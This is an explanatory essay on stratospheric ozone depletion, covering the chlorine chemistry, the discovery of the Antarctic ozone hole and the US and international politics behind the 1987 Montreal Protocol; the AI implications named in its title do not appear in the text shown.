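# Ozone Depletion and the Montreal Protocol: How the Treaty Works, Why It Succeeded, and What It Implies for AI

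## How CFCs destroy ozone, and how this was shown

The ozone layer is the region of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km above the ground, where ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). It is rare, making up about three molecules in every ten million across the whole atmosphere and about one in a hundred thousand where it is densest. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006), which gives these figures, is a review by one of the two chemists who first warned that industry was destroying ozone. Most of the damage comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. The Montreal Protocol is the treaty under which governments ended almost all CFC production.

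Ultraviolet radiation is more energetic and more damaging at shorter wavelengths. Oxygen and ozone together block all ultraviolet shorter than about 290 nanometres. Ozone also blocks much of UV-B, the band from about 290 to 320 nanometres, but some gets through, and DNA absorbs it strongly. Repeated exposure to UV-B over a lifetime is generally accepted as the cause of the most common skin cancers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a rule of thumb that each 1 per cent loss of ozone increases ultraviolet at the ground by about 2 per cent. It also cited a 1982 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that each 1 per cent loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer.

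Chemists first made CFCs in 1928, as a coolant for refrigerators. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the refrigerants of the time were flammable, corrosive and sometimes fatal. CFCs were a great improvement because they react with almost nothing. Demand for them grew by 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975. Manufacturers put CFCs into aerosol cans, car air conditioners and plastic foams, and electronics firms cleaned components with them. By 1968, annual sales of CFC-powered aerosol cans had reached 2.3 billion.

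In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to take "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, set the first limits, which would halve CFC production in steps by the late 1990s. In London in 1990 the parties (the states that have ratified) replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1 January 1996. In Kigali in October 2016 they extended the Protocol to HFCs, later substitutes that contain no chlorine but are strong greenhouse gases. SciTechDaily describes these controls as the Protocol's first adopted solely to protect the climate. Every country has ratified the Protocol, which the International Science Council says was true of no other UN environmental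 agreement by the Protocol's 35th anniversary.

### The argument of 1974

Rowland became interested in CFCs through the measurements of James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector for trace gases. In 1971 Lovelock sampled the air on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found CFC-11 (CCl₃F) in every sample, at 40 to 70 parts per trillion. At that concentration, the whole atmosphere would contain roughly all the CFC-11 ever made, so most of it had escaped into the air and very little had since disappeared.

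In 1973, Rowland began investigating what would eventually happen to CFCs in the atmosphere. He worked at the University of California, Irvine, with Mario Molina, a newly arrived postdoctoral researcher. Neither had much experience of atmospheric chemistry. They started with the processes that remove other gases from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine in about an hour. Rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride within a few months. Hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of the water molecule, attacks almost any compound with a carbon–hydrogen bond, so methyl chloride, the main natural carrier of chlorine, survives for little more than a year.

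None of these processes works on CFCs. They are transparent to the light that reaches the lower atmosphere, they barely dissolve in water, and they have no carbon–hydrogen bond. They therefore drift for decades until some of them reach an altitude of about 30 km, above 98 per cent of the atmosphere. Lower down, oxygen and ozone overhead shield them from ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 230 nanometres, but at that height the light reaches them and breaks off a chlorine atom. Molina and Rowland calculated that an average molecule of CFC-11 would last 40 to 60 years, and one of CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) 75 to 150. Rowland later gave values of 45 and 100 years, based on three decades of further work.

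Sceptics had two objections that measurement could settle. One was weight: a molecule of CFC-11 is 4.7 times as heavy as average air, and some doubted that it could climb to the stratosphere at all. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons carrying evacuated containers, with valves that opened at set pressures on the way. The samples showed CFC-11 thinning out with height just as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before. (Turbulence stirs the air so thoroughly that gases do not sort themselves by weight below about 100 km.)

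The other objection was that some overlooked process in the lower air might be removing CFCs. This was harder to rule out, since a slow process could go unnoticed in a gas with a lifetime of fifty years. But CFCs have no natural source, and manufacturers knew fairly well how much they had made, so chemists could compare the amount released with the amount still in the air. Rowland's group collected samples in remote places from the far north to the far south and found that CFC-11 had risen by about 100 parts per trillion between 1971 and 1979, and by about as much again by 1987. When he presented these measurements, Rowland noted that about 95 per cent of CFCs are released in the Northern Hemisphere, yet concentrations in the Southern Hemisphere are only about 10 per cent lower, because the gas lasts long enough to spread over the whole planet. Automatic stations that have sampled the air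 several times a day since 1978 have also found no significant loss in the lower atmosphere.

### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

That CFCs deliver chlorine to the stratosphere would matter little if each atom destroyed one molecule of ozone. There is far too little chlorine for that. The danger comes from a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

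A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then gives that oxygen to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine atom able to react with ozone again. Sunlight constantly splits ozone, but the free oxygen atom this produces normally joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone again, so no ozone is lost overall. When chlorine monoxide reacts with the free atom first, the ozone does not re-form.

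Chlorine is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, the gas that most often takes it out of the cycle by turning it into hydrogen chloride (HCl). If this were permanent, each chlorine atom would destroy about a thousand ozone molecules. But hydroxyl reacts with hydrogen chloride and frees the chlorine. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which sunlight breaks apart again. Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they store chlorine temporarily. The chlorine stops destroying ozone only when it drifts down to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By Rowland's estimate, one atom has by then destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules.

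CFCs also release fluorine, but a fluorine atom destroys only about 100 ozone molecules before forming hydrogen fluoride, which nothing in the stratosphere breaks up. Bromine hardly reacts with methane, so it stays active most of the time and, atom for atom, destroys 20 to 50 times as much ozone as chlorine. Industry used bromine in halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers.

Because of these differences, regulators need a common scale. The ozone-depletion potential (ODP) of a substance is the amount of ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, whose ODP is defined as 1. It depends on how much chlorine or bromine the substance contains and how much of the substance reaches the stratosphere. HCFCs, the first generation of CFC substitutes, still contain chlorine, but their ODPs are low because they also have a carbon–hydrogen bond, which allows hydroxyl to destroy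 most of them in the lower atmosphere.

A few years before 1974, Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston had described a catalytic cycle in which nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, during a dispute over exhaust from supersonic aircraft. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the chlorine cycle while studying volcanoes and the planned Space Shuttle. In 1974, Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a source of chlorine large enough to matter. A century ago the stratosphere held less than 600 parts per trillion of chlorine, nearly all from methyl chloride; by the early 2000s the total was about 3,000. From their models, Molina and Rowland projected that if emissions stayed at the 1972 level, ozone would settle at 10 per cent or more below normal in the middle of the twenty-first century, and they recommended a worldwide ban.

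Chlorine monoxide can also react with nitric oxide (NO) instead of a free oxygen atom. The products then lead back to ozone, so there is no net loss. Free oxygen atoms increase with altitude much faster than nitric oxide does, so the destructive reaction dominates only above about 30 km. Chemists therefore expected the worst damage at 35 to 40 km, well above most of the ozone.

### Four estimates in eight years

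The discussion so far covers whether CFCs destroy ozone. Official estimates of how much they would destroy fluctuated, which weakened the case against them.

In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences first estimated the eventual ozone loss, at 7.5 per cent. Its report supported the Molina–Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). In November 1979 the Academy raised its estimate to 16.5 per cent, with half of the loss expected within thirty years. A British government report from about the same time concluded that understanding was still too limited for such numbers to mean much, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). The Academy's later revisions supported this caution. It lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent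 in March 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in February 1984 (NJIT).

Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), traced the swings in the forecasts to laboratory chemistry. The stratosphere and the design of the models had changed little. Every model needed the speeds of dozens of reactions, many of them very hard to measure, and the forecast moved each time a laboratory revised one. The early models had also left out some compounds, such as chlorine nitrate, which ties up chlorine and so lowers the calculated damage when it is included.

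Much of the remaining change in the predictions came from revisions to the chemistry of hydroxyl, which controls how quickly chlorine is released from hydrogen chloride. One revision in the 1970s changed the estimated rate of the reaction between nitric oxide and HO₂, which produces hydroxyl. After 1979 the revisions instead lowered the estimated amount of hydroxyl, because new measurements showed that it reacts faster than previously thought with nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and other compounds that use it up. Less hydroxyl meant less active chlorine below 30 km, and Cicerone's figure for the eventual ozone loss fell to "perhaps 6 percent". The decline to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984 followed further laboratory work on the same group of compounds.

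Cicerone had good reasons to think the science was not in disarray. Field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis. All the models predicted that chlorine would strongly deplete ozone at around 40 km, and he did not seriously doubt this. The forecasts were less certain at lower altitudes, where the chemistry is more complicated and winds move gases before they finish reacting. Extra ozone might even form there and offset much of the loss above. The forecasts also depended on chlorine nitrate and several other compounds that nobody had yet detected in the atmosphere. Cicerone wrote that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that he would not be surprised if they kept oscillating.

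He was right that the forecasts could be wrong in either direction, though no one foresaw what the error would be. All the forecasts assumed that only reactions between gases mattered, and revising the reaction speeds could not correct that.

### The hole over Halley Bay

Britain set up a station at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast at 75.5° south, for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Its equipment included a Dobson spectrometer, an instrument whose basic design dated from the 1920s. The spectrometer compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it barely absorbs. The weaker the first is relative to the second, the more ozone lies overhead. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, each equal to the amount that would form a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. A typical reading of 300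 units therefore corresponds to three millimetres of pure ozone.

From the start, the ozone readings at Halley Bay followed a different pattern from those in the Arctic. Ozone stayed level through the winter and well into spring, then rose sharply in November. G. M. B. Dobson, who had designed the instrument, worked out that a belt of strong winds, the polar vortex, closes off the air above Antarctica in winter. Air richer in ozone from lower latitudes cannot get in until the vortex breaks up.

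The October readings were 300 to 320 units in the 1960s, began to fall in the late 1970s, and were below 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published the record in May 1985 and suggested that the decline was connected with rising levels of CFCs in the air. The averages below, which Rowland compiled from the Survey's data, continue past the discovery and show how the loss deepened and spread from spring into summer.

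| Halley Bay, mean ozone (Dobson units) | October | November | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1966 | 304 | 351 | 355 | 319 |
| 1967–1977 | 284 | 343 | 341 | 313 |
| 1978–1988 | 218 | 277 | 323 | 298 |
| 1989–1999 | 142 | 201 | 274 | 277 |

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been mapping ozone over the region since before 1980, and by August 1985 a NASA scientist was showing images from it that confirmed the hole. The loss covered the whole south polar region, which ruled out a faulty instrument or odd local weather at a single station as the cause. The lowest October values in the satellite maps fell from 250 units in 1979 to 175 in 1983 and 125 in 1987. The decline had therefore been in the satellite data for several years before Farman's group announced it using a far simpler instrument.

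No model had predicted anything like this. The Academy's latest estimate was a global average loss of 2 to 4 per cent, many decades in the future, but Halley Bay had already lost more than a third of its October ozone. Balloon soundings also placed the loss at an unexpected altitude, between about 14 and 22 km, where the cycle proposed in 1974 should barely operate because the low spring sun produces very few free oxygen atoms.

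### Clouds, cold and the ClO dimer

Scientists soon proposed three kinds of explanation: a change in the winds and temperatures of the Antarctic stratosphere, a natural change in its nitrogen chemistry, and chlorine from CFCs.

The ozone hole made the Antarctic spring colder, although the cooling had seemed to support the view that a change in the weather caused the hole. Balloon records going back to 1957 show that temperatures in the early 1980s were normal in August and September, before the ozone was lost, and fell behind those of earlier years only from October. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so air that has lost its ozone warms up later in the spring.

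The chlorine explanation had a gap of its own: it needed some way to get chlorine out of its reservoirs quickly, in the dark and the cold. Rowland's colleague Sato had come across part of the answer in 1984, a year before the hole became public. In laboratory vessels, chlorine nitrate reacted very fast with hydrogen chloride and with water, apparently on the walls:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

H₂O + ClONO₂ → HOCl + HNO₃

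These reactions need a surface, so they hardly matter between gases. Over Antarctica, thin clouds of ice and nitric acid provide that surface. The clouds can form even in the very dry stratosphere because the winter temperature inside the vortex drops below −78 °C. Experiments published in 1987 showed that both reactions run rapidly on ice of this kind. During the polar night, reactions on the clouds turn stored chlorine into molecular chlorine (Cl₂) and hypochlorous acid (HOCl), which both break apart as soon as the sun returns.

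The clouds do something else that makes matters worse. They hold on to the nitric acid, which leaves the air with very little nitrogen dioxide. Normally nitrogen dioxide would lock chlorine monoxide up again as chlorine nitrate. Without it, chlorine monoxide builds up to parts per billion, and at that concentration its molecules begin to meet one another. They pair up into a dimer, ClOOCl, and a new cycle starts:

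ClO + ClO → ClOOCl

ClOOCl + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle doesn't require free oxygen atoms, so it can run at low altitude in weak sunlight. It also depends steeply on the amount of chlorine, because it starts with a collision between two chlorine monoxide molecules. Doubling their concentration makes this first step four times as fast. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina proposed the cycle in 1987. It explains the season and altitude of the hole, and why it forms over Antarctica. The Arctic stratosphere is seldom cold enough for long enough to produce such clouds on the same scale.

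### The flights of August and September 1987

The mechanism fit the observations but still had to be tested by looking for chlorine monoxide at the altitude where the ozone was disappearing. In 1986 a team at the American base at McMurdo looked for it from the ground by detecting the molecule's faint microwave emission. They found the modest high-altitude layer that the 1974 chemistry predicted, and a much larger, unpredicted layer below it, between 15 and 21 km.

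The 1987 expedition flew an ER-2, a research aircraft that cruises at about 18 km, from Punta Arenas in southern Chile across the edge of the vortex over the Antarctic Peninsula. Its instruments measured chlorine monoxide and ozone side by side. On 23 August, the first successful flight, chlorine monoxide inside the vortex was at parts-per-billion levels, but ozone was much the same inside as outside. The sun had been back for only a few days. On 16 September chlorine monoxide was again high, and about two-thirds of the ozone at that altitude had gone. The edge of the vortex was ragged that day, so the aircraft passed in and out of disturbed air repeatedly, and each time chlorine monoxide rose, ozone fell.

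Neither flight would have been as persuasive alone. With only the September data, a doubter could say that polar air is rich in chlorine monoxide and poor in ozone for unrelated reasons. The August flight rules that out because it found the chlorine monoxide already present before the ozone disappeared, which happened after the sun had had time to act.

By coincidence, 16 September was also the day of the signing in Montreal. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon has recalled that measurements from the air were still going on over Antarctica as the agreement was being signed, and the International Science Council counts the treaty as an early case of precaution for that reason. This is fair as far as the hole is concerned. The negotiators had the 1974 chemistry, a decade of measurements confirming where CFCs go, the Halley Bay record with its satellite confirmation, and the first results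 from McMurdo. The flight data that tied the hole to chlorine came too late for them. (How much the hole weighed in the talks is a question for the history of the negotiations.)

No official assessment had yet found a loss of total ozone outside Antarctica. As late as 1985, statistical reviews of the northern Dobson stations reported no significant change. Neil Harris and Rowland doubted the reviews' method, which assumed that any loss would be equal in all seasons and gave most weight to summer, when readings vary least. In 1986 they analyzed the record from Arosa, Switzerland, unbroken since 1931, treating each calendar month as a separate series. Several autumn and winter months had less ozone after 1970 than in the four decades before. Stations in Maine and North Dakota also showed winter losses.

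The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group working under NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, extended this test in its 1988 report. It took all 18 stations between 35° and 60° north with at least 22 years of data and compared 1965–1975 with 1976–1986, using eleven-year periods to cancel out the effect of the solar cycle. All 18 stations had less winter ozone in the later period. This was the first official assessment to find a statistically significant loss of total ozone over the northern temperate zone, where much of the world's population lives, and CFCs were the leading suspected cause. Soon afterwards, the companies that made CFCs accepted a complete phase-out as the goal, when the Protocol required only a 50% cut.

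## From aerosol bans to the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1987

When Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. American shoppers responded anyway by buying fewer spray cans, the one CFC product they could easily give up. Spray cans accounted for more than half of the CFCs used in the United States in the mid-1970s, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1993). Pump sprays and other propellant gases did the same job.

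### The spray can

In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest US aerosol maker, announced that it would remove CFCs from its products. According to the company, now called SC Johnson, an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. Johnson Wax's chief executive went ahead, although his own scientists would say only that the ozone hypothesis "may be possible". Other large consumer-goods companies followed, and soon up to 25 per cent of the CFC business of DuPont, the largest producer, was at risk. In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) concluded that the market had moved faster than the political system.

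Some states moved quickly too. Oregon became the first to ban CFCs in aerosols, also in June 1975, and New York required a label on cans containing them. Federal agencies took longer. A government task force left the decision to the coming Academy report. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected a ban sought by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, for lack of evidence that CFCs harmed ozone, according to NJIT. In October 1976, EPA and the Food and Drug Administration proposed a phase-out despite the Academy's advice to wait. CPSC later granted an NRDC petition for a ban on CFC propellants. It estimated that the phase-out would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold in the country each year.

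The three agencies issued the final order in March 1978. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them on 15 December. Shipments of old stock between states ended on 15 April 1979. Some inhalers, contraceptive foams, insecticides and aircraft-maintenance sprays were exempt. The ban covered CFCs only as propellants, so a spray could still contain them as a solvent or active ingredient, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

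EPA later credited the ban with cutting aerosol use of CFCs by about 95 per cent and total American use by nearly half. Shoppers and companies deserve part of that credit, because aerosol use had already fallen by about two-fifths before any federal restriction took effect. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) put releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977.

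A few other governments acted at about the same time. Sweden scheduled an aerosol ban to start on 30 June 1979. Canada obtained a voluntary reduction while it prepared regulations, and the Netherlands required only a label. According to Jehn's summary of the academic literature on the treaty, pressure from a worried public also led Norway to begin phasing out CFCs early.

### Growth elsewhere, and a different rule in Europe

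The reduction did not last, because none of the aerosol bans covered refrigerators, car air conditioners or plastic foams. By the mid-1980s, growth in these uses had more than offset the earlier fall, and DuPont's scientists expected the growth to continue at several per cent a year. The National Academies named this growth as one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived.

In 1980, after the Academy raised its forecast of ozone loss to about 16 per cent, EPA proposed to extend its rules to other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban the chemicals altogether. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobby was hardly necessary. Public interest had faded once the spray cans were gone, the Academy soon cut its forecast to a fraction of the earlier figure, and the new Reagan administration had little sympathy for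 more regulation.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had chosen a different rule. Its members agreed in 1979 to limit CFC production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, and the Community later capped its plants' capacity and cut aerosol use by 30 per cent. A capacity cap is a loose limit because a company with partly idle plants can raise its output for years without building anything. Meanwhile, European producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the American ban lost US manufacturers about 20 per cent of the world market.

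### Vienna: a treaty without limits

In 1981 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a working group to draft an ozone treaty. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed a bloc there that diplomats called the Toronto Group. The United States wanted every country to ban CFCs in aerosols, and the European Community answered with its own 30 per cent cut, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student paper that shares its title with a well-known book on the talks.

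Each side wanted its own existing law applied to the other. A worldwide aerosol ban would have cost American companies nothing at home, since they had already lost that market, but their European competitors would have lost a large share of their sales. The Community's rule required no new sacrifice from its own companies and left them free to use their spare capacity.

Self-interest aside, both rules had a weakness. An aerosol ban brings a large cut at once but does nothing about refrigerators and foams, and American figures already showed how quickly growth in those uses could offset the cut. A cap on capacity covers every use but may not reduce emissions for many years. A workable treaty would need to limit the total, as the European rule did, and set that limit low enough to force a cut, as the American ban did.

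Neither side gave way in time, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 provided only for research, monitoring and the exchange of data. Many were disappointed, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But the delegates also passed a resolution asking UNEP to start negotiating a protocol with binding controls, with a target date of 1987. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the political scientist Adil Najam compares such a convention to an empty shell that later protocols fill with duties. This approach was useful because it let governments keep negotiating towards a deadline before they could agree on limits.

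### The American demand for 95 per cent

American officials had a legal reason to want a protocol soon. Rabin notes in *Ozone Depletion Revisited* that the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act directed EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to stratospheric ozone. The law applied even without proof of damage, as long as a substance "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, as Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later explained to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005).

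NRDC sued to make EPA use this power. Declassified papers accompanying National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the State Department feared that if the talks failed, judges would force the agency to cut CFCs in the United States alone, at the expense of American industry. The lawsuit therefore gave even officials unconcerned about ozone depletion a reason to prefer a treaty that also bound foreign competitors. In September 1986 the Alliance, with DuPont's support, accepted international limits.

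Formal talks opened in December 1986, and the American delegation asked for a 95 per cent cut in CFCs. EPA officials said publicly that chlorine would keep building up in the atmosphere unless CFC production fell at once by 85 per cent. Canada, the Nordic countries and New Zealand were sympathetic. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed deep cuts. Most developing countries had little interest, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that it was a rich man's problem with a rich man's solution.

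Benedick blamed European industry for the Community's resistance. He told the Senate that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that the Americans once came across an official Community instruction typed on Atochem's letterhead. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated the main control clauses for the United States, saw the dispute differently. In an interview with ADST, which collects the oral histories of American diplomats, he called it close to a trade negotiation, with American companies ahead in developing substitutes, ICI behind, and each government representing its own companies. He thought that Benedick had mistaken commercial caution for hostility to the environment. The two men agreed on the facts and differed mainly on how virtuous the American side had been.

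By the end of April 1987, after a third round of talks in Geneva, the countries had narrowed their differences. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, told his superiors at the State Department that Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had brought the countries within reach of agreement. The chairman's draft now called for an immediate freeze followed by scheduled reductions, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (1987). U.S. State Department officials noted that June that the main remaining disagreement was over the size of those reductions.

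### What exactly to limit

The delegations also disagreed about what to limit. The Community wanted to limit only production, while the Americans and most other delegations wanted to limit consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports.

The choice between limiting production and limiting consumption mattered because the Community exported about 40 per cent of the CFCs it made. A region that makes 100 tonnes, uses 60 and exports 40 could meet a 40 per cent cut in production by ending its exports. It could still supply all its own users, and its foreign customers would bear the whole loss. A 40 per cent cut in consumption would instead reduce its own users' supply from 60 tonnes to 36. But a limit on consumption alone would still allow unlimited production for export.

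Over dinner and, by his account, too much beer, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission came up with the plan to control both. It also gave companies some freedom to move production between plants and across borders, because a chemical plant is not worth running much below 70 per cent of capacity and it makes more sense to close some plants and run the rest near capacity. Both men had instructions to hold firm, so they asked the Swedish delegate to propose the plan. Each then told the room that it sounded interesting and that he would take it home. EPA still objected, and Reinstein had to overrule it during the first week in Montreal. In ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains*, Suzanne Butcher, a State Department official who worked on the talks, also recalls that the combined limit broke the deadlock.

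### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

As diplomats neared agreement on a text, several departments in Washington tried to reverse the American position. The argument took place in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the departments of Commerce and Agriculture and from the White House budget and science offices. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow who favoured a freeze, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down.

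Hodel's group focused on the second stage of the proposed cuts, an extra 30 per cent that would bring the total to 50 per cent. State and EPA replied that a treaty with only a 20 per cent cut could be worse than none, because governments would believe they had done enough.

In May the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical of regulation, produced a cost-benefit study. It estimated that the first stage, a freeze and a 20 per cent cut, would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that the second, a further 30 per cent cut, would prevent another 78,700. It put the benefits of the first stage at about 100 times the costs, without counting non-fatal skin cancers or cataracts. The case for the second stage was weaker, but the economists judged that it too appeared to be worth the money. The study removed the opponents' best argument, that regulation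 would cost more than it was worth.

Secretary of State George Shultz pressed Meese to take the matter to the President, but Meese wanted more discussion in the cabinet first. On 18 June, the day of the decisive meeting, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialed every option that State and EPA supported.

Why he did so is still unclear. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. Benedick also told the Senate that a backlash helped bring about the decision, after some opponents made themselves ridiculous by claiming that cowboy hats and sunglasses would solve the problem. The National Security Archive also cites the economists' study and the weakness of the administration's conservatives during the Iran-Contra hearings. Doctors had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987, and some scholars suspect that this influenced him,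 though nobody has shown that it did.

Reagan approved a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by a cut of 20 per cent and, eight years after the treaty took effect, a further 30 per cent. This was a victory for the advocates of a strong treaty, though the cuts were a little over half of what the American delegation had asked for at the start.

### The bargain of 16 September 1987

The treaty that delegates adopted in Montreal largely followed this plan. It froze the use of five CFCs from 1 July 1989 and required cuts of 20 per cent by 1994 and 50 per cent by 1999. For three halons it required only a freeze, partly because the American and Soviet armed forces wanted them for fighting fires in aircraft. The parties would restrict trade with countries that did not join, and developing countries with low consumption could delay the controls for ten years.

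If EPA was right that stopping chlorine from building up required an 85 per cent cut, the treaty's 50 per cent cut was not enough. The treaty made sense mainly as a first step, and it provided for regular reviews of the limits as the science developed. According to the International Science Council, the political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor describe the agreement behind it as a "thin" consensus, in which negotiators shared only a limited view of the risk.

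Accounts of the treaty often give the impression that the whole world signed it that day. In fact 24 countries and the European Community did, according to a cable sent to American embassies the following month, U.S. State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). They were:

- **Western Europe:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
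- **Other industrial countries:** Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States
- **Developing countries:** Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Panama, Senegal, Togo and Venezuela

The cable mentions some confusion about Denmark, which may be why EPA's later history counts only 23 signatories. Another 31 countries took part in the conference without signing immediately, including Australia, Brazil, China, South Korea, Spain and the Soviet Union. India sent an observer who did not speak. Reinstein is therefore mistaken in recalling that developing countries, and South Korea in particular, were absent from Montreal.

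EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* makes a similar error when it reports that 46 countries signed on 16 September. That figure is the total for the whole period when the treaty was open for signature, according to the official status table reproduced by Taiwan's National Development Council. Argentina and Australia, for example, signed only in June 1988, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Signing also did not bind a country until it ratified the treaty, and ratification became universal only decades later.

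For the treaty to take effect, at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had to ratify it. This protected countries that ratified early, since none would have to make cuts while most of its competitors carried on as before. In June, White House staff had asked the State Department to aim for a threshold well above the 50 per cent that its negotiators had in mind. Enough countries ratified in time for the treaty to enter into force on its target date, 1 January 1989.

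### How much the ozone hole mattered

Many writers treat the discovery of the Antarctic hole in May 1985 as the cause of the treaty. EARTH Magazine writes that leaders and scientists "sprang into action" after it, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) describes the Protocol as "spurred on" by the hole. Jehn, following a 2019 study by Albrecht and Parker, calls the discovery a focusing event, meaning a sudden, dramatic event that makes a long-standing worry urgent. Reinstein, who attended the talks, also listed it among the big events that affected them.

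Benedick gave the ozone hole much less weight. He told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that might have natural causes. The case for controls rested instead on the models' forecasts for the rest of the world, which predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The available measurements of ultraviolet at the ground even showed a decrease. By his account, proof that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing.

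Documents from 1987 support him. The White House (1987) memorandum of 25 June, which set out the American position, refers to chemicals believed capable of "future depletion" of ozone, although British scientists had reported the loss over Halley Bay two years earlier. Even in its October cable, sent after the first results of the Antarctic flights, the State Department attributed the hole to both chemistry and weather and promised a fuller interpretation in about six months. Governments had not yet reached a conclusion about the cause of the hole, so their negotiators could hardly have relied on one.

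Nor can the hole explain why the talks began. The resolution that set them in motion dates from March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, and CFC production was already growing again. (GESDA makes the opposite mistake and dates the discovery to two months after the signing.)

Still, the hole plausibly hardened the American demand. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one. In the spring of 1986 American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and David Doniger of NRDC warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl look like a rubbish fire. Lee Thomas, the new head of EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. DuPont began to review its position that June, aware that the political mood was changing.

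The discovery of the ozone hole did much less to soften the resistance. The clearest case is Britain, whose scientists had found the hole but whose government remained one of the main opponents of strong controls. According to Benedick, the government even stopped funding the Antarctic research that had led to the discovery, and American chemical companies paid for the work instead. The evidence suggests that the hole raised public pressure in countries already inclined to act, and that it became decisive as scientific evidence only after 1987, when governments returned to tighten the treaty.

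### Why the image worked

The term "ozone hole" reached people the earlier forecasts had not reached. A slow decline of a few per cent in an invisible gas is hard to picture. Maxwell and Briscoe, citing earlier work, argue that a "decreasing trend" could never have drawn the same attention from the press and the public.

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar offered a fuller explanation in 2000, which Jehn summarises. People cannot follow most of science, so they take in a new finding only if it connects with something they already know, is useful in daily life or conversation, and seems urgent. The ozone hole met all three conditions. Viewers of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* already knew what a protective shield was and what happened when it failed. The size of the loss had surprised even the experts. The finding also came with practical advice to stay out of the sun.

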